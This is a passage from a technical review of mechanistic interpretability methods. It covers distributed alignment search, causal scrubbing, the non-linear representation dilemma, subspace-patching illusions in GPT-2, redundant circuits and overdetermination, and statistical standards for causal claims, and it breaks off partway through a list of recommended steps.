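In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model that people actually used. They studied it on the price-range task with Boundless DAS, a version of the method that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Alpaca's behaviour matched an algorithm with two yes/no variables. Some of the same researchers later reported IIA of around 85%, even on prompts that differed from those used in the search. That is well above what guessing would give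 on a balanced set of yes/no questions, but the algorithm still mispredicts the result of roughly one intervention in seven.

Researchers have since used similar linear methods to look for variables in arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and syntax. In 2025, Sun and colleagues introduced HyperDAS, which trains a second network to help locate a variable.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing. This test changes the network's activations as much as the hypothesis allows while keeping every variable in the proposed algorithm at its original value, then checks whether the model's performance stays the same. An interchange intervention instead changes a variable and checks for the predicted new answer.

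Suppose the hypothesis is that component A carries "above the lower bound", component B carries "below the upper bound", and nothing else at that depth matters. On the prompt about an item costing 7 and a range of 5 to 10, the test would make three replacements:

- **Component A** gets its activation from any prompt where the price is above the lower bound, such as 9 with a range of 3 to 8.
- **Component B** gets its activation from any prompt where the price is below the upper bound, such as 6 with a range of 8 to 12.
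- **Everything else** gets its activations from randomly chosen prompts.

The correct answer to both of these prompts is no, but the scrubbed model should still answer yes. Researchers repeat this on many prompts and compare the scrubbed model's average loss with the original model's. If the hypothesis also covers earlier steps, they scrub the inputs to each component in the same way.

Causal scrubbing randomises everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, so it directly tests the claim that nothing else matters. An ordinary interchange intervention leaves the other activations at their base values, so the network may still be using information that the algorithm ignores. However, causal scrubbing is a poor test of whether a hypothesis is too detailed. If someone claims that component A depends on every detail of the prompt, the only allowed replacement for A's activation is that same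 activation, so the claim passes automatically. Interchange interventions can expose this mistake if the hypothesis also predicts how changing those details should affect the answer. Geiger and colleagues include both methods in their general theory of causal abstraction, along with path patching, ablation and steering.

### A map that fits any algorithm

DAS learns its alignment map, the function that says which part of the activations stands for which variable. The map in DAS is a rotation, so it is linear. This assumes that the network stores variables in linear subspaces, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, on five assumptions:

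- It is possible to number all the inputs in a list, which may be infinite. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
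- The network solves the task.

Real networks may not satisfy all of these assumptions exactly, but the assumptions are fairly mild, and none of them concerns *how* the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore that computers round numbers.

In the proof, the map does all the difficult computation. A single real number can take more values than there are inputs in a list, so the map can encode the whole input in every coordinate it creates. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable. Patching in a coordinate from another input creates a combination that no single input produces. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which ones. The map can therefore use activations that make the network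 give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

A small example, adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard, shows a map doing part of an algorithm's work. A network for hierarchical equality has two internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. D₂ is the final answer, which the network computes directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. D₁ has no effect on the output, so this doesn't look like the two-step algorithm. But we can define new variables:

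B₁ = D₁,  B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. When both pairs match, all four variables are 1. We can then set B₁ to 0, its value on an input whose first pair differs, and keep B₂ at 1. To translate this change back into D₁ and D₂, the map has to make them equal, so it sets both to 0. The output changes from 1 to 0, as the two-step algorithm predicts. But the network only copied D₂ to the output, after the map had compared the two pairs and set D₂ to the new answer.

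The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They compared neurons, rotations and reversible neural networks of various sizes as alignment maps. For a small network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, while a reversible network gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The results from rotations alone might therefore suggest that the variables are easier to find early in the network. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

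They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names in the sentence. With a reversible network as the alignment map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the random ones. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. These experiments were run without the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice a flexible map can make up for a network's inability to solve the task.

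Some of the results are less worrying. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. But IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also learn some of the task. For one hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first object to a variable, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small for this algorithm.

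They also tested an alignment map for indirect object identification on names absent from its training data, and IIA was low. The perfect scores came from test sentences whose names also appeared in training. A map can learn to produce the right answer for particular names, and so do well on new sentences with those names, without finding a variable that the network uses.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A compromise would have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a complex enough probe may learn a concept itself instead of finding it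 in the network. Interventions were supposed to settle that argument, but it arises again when alignment maps are flexible.

### Which maps should count?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if implementing a computation only means that a system's states can be paired with the computation's states, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by requiring the causal relations to match too. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger version of this argument, because it applies even when the causal relations match.

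They accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, such as all linear maps or all invertible ones. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when any map is allowed, because this still offers a form of control. Someone who knows the map can set any of the algorithm's variables and get the predicted result.

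They do require the interventions to be modular. An experimenter must be able to change one variable without disturbing the others, and changing two variables must have the same result in either order. This requirement excludes some arbitrary pairings of states, but the maps in the theorem satisfy it.

Their main reply is that implementing an algorithm is different from being explained by it. Besides explaining the behaviour we have already observed, we almost always want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by using the two-step algorithm, we expect the child to manage with arrows as well, provided they can tell up from down. If Alpaca compares a price with two bounds, it shouldn't matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An algorithm supports such predictions only if its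 variables are part of how the system itself works, so that new inputs set them correctly. They cite evidence from language models that variables found with linear maps help predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly, which is a modest reason to prefer linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, though researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. They don't propose linearity as a general rule, and expect that the right restriction may depend on the system and the task.

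The reply explains why the theorem doesn't make every successful alignment worthless. We would expect a map that had memorised its training data to fail on unseen names, as this one did, and a map that works on very different inputs deserves more trust. The Alpaca result looks better by this standard than the 100% scores on random models, because its map was linear and worked on unfamiliar prompts. But the reply doesn't solve the dilemma, because it gives no rule for choosing the class of maps before an experiment. A test of generalisation is also only as demanding as the difference between the training and test inputs. The random models passed a test with new sentences but failed one with new names, and a map could pass with new names but fail on something else.

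Requiring patched activations to resemble natural ones would not be enough either. Suppose the algorithm predicts "Mary" after a patch. Some real input leads the network to answer "Mary", and many activations close to the ones it produces also lead to "Mary", because small changes to activations rarely change the answer. An unrestricted map could use one of those. The patched activations would then be almost indistinguishable from natural ones, but we would still learn nothing from the algorithm about how the network works.

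### Can a patch create the variable it seems to find?

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem, but linear maps have problems of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a linear subspace can change the output in the expected way by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

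h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third neuron still has its original value. The patch produces this output by using the difference between the inputs in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

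Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the right name comes first or second. They searched the residual stream just before the name movers and the MLP just before that point, which earlier work had found to play almost no part in the task. An MLP in this model has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. They could therefore remove the disconnected part of the direction and check whether the patch still worked. For the residual stream, where no part is strictly disconnected, they removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

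| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

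A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a higher figure means it prefers the wrong one. The direction in the residual stream passes the test easily, and two other checks support it. It is similar to the direction that most affects where the name movers attend (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Removing a part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of that direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP has no such effect.

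Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger. They argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction, whether or not the MLP has a role in the task.

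In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as part of how a network represents information, because activations can vary in ways that later layers cannot read. They also make three specific objections.

Wu and colleagues applied the test for an illusion to the third neuron in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a relevant part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched only the relevant part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this calculation the test would wrongly reject the third neuron.

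The result depends on the length of the direction, however. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and the relevant part is shorter. Correcting the length removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the problem worse. The corrected direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. This doesn't show that the test works, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The network has only one output, so both directions have the same relevant part once their lengths are equal. The small network shows how a dormant pathway can work, but it can't show whether the test would detect one. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test is more informative there.

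Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got similar results, with IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, which would leave no successful explanation to call an illusion. They also criticise the logit measure because it can show a large effect when the answer stays the same. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half.

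But GPT-2 starts out much more confident than that. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of it would leave odds of about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in one MLP, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Someone who measured logits could easily conclude that the MLP contributes to the task, a mistake they would avoid by relying on IIA.

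Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make a larger version of GPT-2 give the wrong location for a landmark, and again the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Their objection is a good reason not to treat these directions as explanations of how the model recalls facts, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

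Makelov and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from the facts experiment, and this lesson holds despite the objection. They show that patching a single direction is closely related to a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's weights. Such an edit can work by creating a new pathway, so its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact in that layer. This would explain why other researchers found that edits work even in layers that don't seem to hold the fact.

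Both groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 and accept that DAS found a meaningful direction in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the later conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues. The groups' disagreement is partly about what counts as a real variable. The direction in the MLP is a weak variable if the term covers anything that gives an experimenter control over the output. But if a variable has to be something the network uses on ordinary inputs, the experiment with random weights is strong evidence that the direction isn't one, because it doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

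Explaining a network's ordinary behaviour requires the stricter definition, and Makelov and colleagues are right that a successful patch doesn't meet it. Liu and Chen's later experiments support their concern, since DAS often used the pathways planted in language models when those pathways were available. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given position has to pass through it, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

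Wu and colleagues used DAS for such a check, searching for the position of the names at several points in the layer that adds most of this information to the residual stream. IIA was about 11% at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention module and 69% at the layer's output. No single attention head in the layer scored above 0%. Leaving out either of two S-inhibition heads reduced the score the most, but those two heads together scored less than 20%. Patching one head at a time would therefore have missed this variable, which many heads carry together.

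## Redundant parts and rival explanations

Experiments on one component at a time can also mislead when several components could each do the whole job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy X, and the output is

Y = A OR B

The output always equals X. Zeroing either component alone doesn't change it, but zeroing both makes it 0 on every input. This is the OR pattern that Heimersheim and Nanda described.

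Someone searching for a circuit finds too many answers. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly when everything outside them is set to zero: A alone, B alone, and the two together. Only the empty circuit fails, because it gives the wrong answer whenever X is 1. Choosing the smallest circuit that works rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no selection rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

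Further interventions can break it. A circuit that leaves out a component implies that setting this component by hand has no effect, which gives the following predictions for the output:

| Intervention | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
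| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 0 rules out the circuit with A only, and setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with B only. The circuit with both components matches the network on every row. Each of the two smallest circuits therefore leaves out one of the network's two pathways, and the preference for small circuits had excluded the correct circuit.

*Dead Salmons* proves that, as long as some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In this example, it is obvious which interventions to add. In a large network, however, two pathways may be redundant on some inputs and not on others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

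### Causes that ablation overlooks

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a systematic problem for interpretability, because ablation relies on a counterfactual definition of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break.

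Partial redundancy causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0.9 and feed a third, which outputs their sum up to a maximum of 1. Removing either neuron lowers the output by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1. A researcher who keeps only components with individual effects above 0.2 would discard both.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Philosophers call this preemption. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are like Billy's rock because they take over the copying when the main name movers stop working. Mueller expects ablation to find the active component in such cases and miss the backup. But if the backup compensates well enough, ablating the active component has little effect, so ablation can miss that component too. In the indirect object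 identification (IOI) circuit, breaking the name movers had less effect than breaking their backups.

Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues described it in attention heads in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers also compensate for an ablated layer, and named this the Hydra effect. Researchers can partly correct for self-repair by preventing later heads from compensating, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for the name movers.

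Ablation may also overlook causes early in a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect an intermediate step but have little effect on the output.

Mueller found such components in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced how the model continues numbered lists, and their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's next word. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. It also contained features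 for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. Including every local cause would make a circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some and using more varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

Mueller points out that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Experiments that test one component at a time would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds, which is more serious than missing causes at random. Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same answer, their effects usually add up, so experiments can still detect each one.

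### Counting every explanation of a small network

How many explanations can fit one network? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to count them. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including

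(X₁ OR X₂) AND NOT (X₁ AND X₂)

(X₁ AND NOT X₂) OR (X₂ AND NOT X₁)

Explaining the network means saying which combination of gates it uses and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They tried every possible circuit, removing everything outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that was consistent with its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.
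- **From algorithm to network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate variables, accepting only an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, with perfect ones for both algorithms.

These counts exclude trivial variations such as swapping the meanings of 0 and 1. They also exclude labels that cover several neurons in a circuit, so the full number could be higher. But the circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with harmless connections added, just as the circuit with A and B contains the circuit with A. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

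They then trained many networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search had to skip the largest circuits.

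Training one network on several tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks, all of width three, to compute between one and six gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four tasks, then showed no clear change. This is likely because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts are dispensable. Language models perform an enormous number of tasks but also have an enormous number of parts, and we can't tell from these experiments which matters more.

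A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of them.

The search for mappings provides stronger evidence than the search for gate labels. The gate labels only have to fit the activations on ordinary inputs, so it is not surprising that thousands do. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each passed every interchange intervention. Unrestricted alignment maps can make any algorithm fit, but these mappings had to give each variable its own group of neurons.

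### Circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They learned a mask over the model's connections that kept its answers right. After finding one circuit, they ran the method again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. They required each circuit to work with every other connection set to zero.

On the IOI task, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

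Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. When they removed the connections of the 1,158-connection circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 93% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. If the two circuits were independent pathways, like A and B in the OR example, the other one should have kept working.

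The few connections that the circuits share seem to be responsible for the circuits' accuracy. Across 20 runs of the search, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits are rival explanations, because most of the connections in each may hardly matter.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 connections to three, which still gave 86.7% accuracy. The three form a single path from the input through the first MLP to the values of one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In this circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then read the repeated name twice and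 the other name once, so it would lower the repeated name's score more.

If that is how the circuit works, it solves the task by counting names. In the intact model, the same head mostly attends to the right name and suppresses it. The circuit would then implement a working algorithm using the model's parts, but not the algorithm the model uses.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three connections is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This pattern makes one-at-a-time ablation unreliable. When they excluded all three connections from the search, no circuit for the whole task exceeded 80% accuracy.

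They did find accurate circuits without the three connections after separating the prompts by the order of the names. But this separation also makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without detecting any repetition.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of objective causes much of the variety. They used Edge Pruning, which also trains masks, with two objectives. When the objective only required a circuit to produce the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When it required a circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Fewer circuits could meet the stricter objective, although the ones found still differed.

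Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many rival circuits. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the size of the model, while a circuit's output only has to stay on the right side of the decision threshold. Many different sets of contributions must therefore add up to nearly the same result. This explains well why rival circuits exist, but it also suggests that producing the right answer is only weak evidence that a circuit is the model's mechanism.

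### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. Their prompts contain five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the same five words again. The model must then predict the target. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a condition with a natural mixture. They ran the ACDC search algorithm three times per condition for each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits in total.

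The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models. But repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Different lists of connections are therefore not enough to show that the models process rare and common words separately.

Makou and colleagues tested what the differences did by starting with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the band where the search had found them. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was between 81% and 97% of the benefit to the connections' own band.

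The connections common to all five conditions were not enough to do the task well. In the largest model, they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share a core of connections, but any one search may miss some of them.

The researchers also swapped residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

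These results would mean little if the tests could never detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

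The results were similar on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, where connections found for one frequency band gave other bands 94–99% of the benefit. On the copying task, Makou and colleagues found an advantage of about two or three percentage points for a circuit's own band, but it largely disappeared under zero ablation. The study covers one family of models. Its circuits also don't distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the models could still specialise at those levels.

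One can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that two identical circuits must process their inputs in the same way. Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026) found that the same attention head can carry different signals on different IOI templates.

### How much of a neuron group is necessary?

Yavuz studied redundancy inside small groups of neurons in response to an example in Cammarata's essay for Goodfire. In that example, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B name Simba instead of Scar as the killer of Simba's father in *The Lion King*. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were needed.

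Yavuz tried this in three smaller models with his set of 20 two-step questions, using only the ones each model could answer reliably. For each question, he ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. This usually changed the model's answer from the final answer (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

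| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the full group changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changed the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Changed answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each produce | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
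| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The last two rows show how much the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate one fell, as a multiple of the original preference. The model's answer changes when this multiple exceeds 1.

The full group was never necessary, but two non-overlapping subsets that each change the answer need not be copies of each other. Suppose six neurons each lower the preference by 0.4 times its original size, and their effects add. Any three lower it by 1.2 times its original size, which is enough to change the answer, so the six can be split into two groups of three that each change it. No neuron duplicates another, and removing any one has a visible effect. Yavuz's results look more like this than like the OR example, since adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well (R² of 0.84–0.90).

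Alternatives were more common when a model was less confident, because a weaker preference takes fewer neurons to overturn. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the preference was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

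The groups had similar effects on rephrased questions, and the ranking of all the subsets by effect hardly changed (correlations of 0.97–0.98). The groups' weak effect on other questions is evidence that they were specific to their content, but only to a limited degree. When Yavuz patched a group with activations from a different two-step question, the preference for the right answer still fell by a median of about 85–92% of its original size. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

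### What do rival explanations mean?

The circuits that Makou and colleagues found are best read as partly different pieces of one computation, recovered by different searches. This is because the circuits worked across conditions, most of what mattered was in a core they shared, and the tests could detect separate mechanisms when they existed. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that the search is unstable and that different subgraphs can be equivalent. They do not claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways. Showing that would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

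Weak search criteria seem to be the better explanation for the low-overlap circuits in GPT-2. A search that only rewards circuits for producing the right answer can assemble an algorithm that the model does not use, particularly when it sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Stricter criteria would include whether the circuit matches the model's full predictions and responds to interventions as the model does.

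However, stricter criteria do not always leave only one explanation. The mappings for the XOR network passed every interchange intervention, yet some implied different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. Perhaps the network supports more than one description, and no single algorithm is the correct one. *Dead Salmons* points out that someone who believes there is one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

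The evidence does not yet show that large models lack a correct decomposition. In the OR example, the ambiguity came from too few interventions and a preference for small circuits, and the correct circuit includes both pathways. Nobody has counted all the explanations of a language model under similarly demanding tests. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features, and analysts' choices change the circuits they report, so some disagreements come from the units and methods rather than from the network.

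### When non-uniqueness matters

**Prediction.** Rival explanations are harmless as long as they make the same predictions. Suppose that, in the OR example, A copies one input, X, and B copies another, W, and that X and W were always equal in the test data. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both match the network perfectly on that data. But on a new input with X = 0 and W = 1, the network outputs 1 while the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only tests where X and W differ, or interventions on A and B, could have revealed this in advance. For the copying circuits in Pythia, by contrast, a circuit from one search worked about equally well on data from another, so the choice between them made little practical difference.

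A developer editing a model needs only one working pathway to make it produce a certain answer, but must disable every pathway that could restore an ability to remove it. In the OR example, ablating A leaves the behaviour unchanged, even though A alone is a perfect circuit. Mueller suggests that overlooked causes may partly explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the components with the largest causal effects were not the best places to edit a model. Before relying on a removal, a developer would need to search the edited model for alternative pathways, because testing the original circuit cannot show which ones replace it.

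**Understanding.** What a model computes matters more than where the computation happens. A researcher who finds one of two circuits that copy a word in the same way through different heads has understood how the model copies. But an algorithm that detects repetition and one that counts names give different accounts of why the model answers as it does, and at most one may describe its normal operation. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows. In the OR example, before anyone intervenes on A or B, a researcher would report that either pathway is enough to explain the output, rather than pick one.

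## Statistical standards for causal claims

Rival explanations can remain even when researchers measure every effect exactly. In practice, researchers estimate effects from a limited set of prompts, often after trying many components and settings, so a finding may also be an artifact of the sample or method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate with error and test it against explicit alternatives.

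The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict what the photographs showed. A scan measures so many places that some signals will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

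A neural network with random weights can play the part of the salmon, because it has learned nothing. Researchers have obtained plausible findings on random networks from several kinds of method:

- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most
- probes
- sparse autoencoders (SAEs)
- circuit discovery
- causal abstraction, when the alignment map is flexible enough

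### Explanations as estimates

*Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer causal questions about the network. The researcher chooses the questions and how much each one counts, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. The loss of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Many familiar scores fit this formula. If the questions are interchange interventions, and the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L. Researchers can only ask a limited number of questions on a limited number of prompts, so they never observe L itself. In practice, this suggests five steps:

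1. State the estimand, including the behaviour, the prompts and the interventions.
2. Choose a null model, which is a network or dataset without the mechanism in question, and run the same analysis on it.
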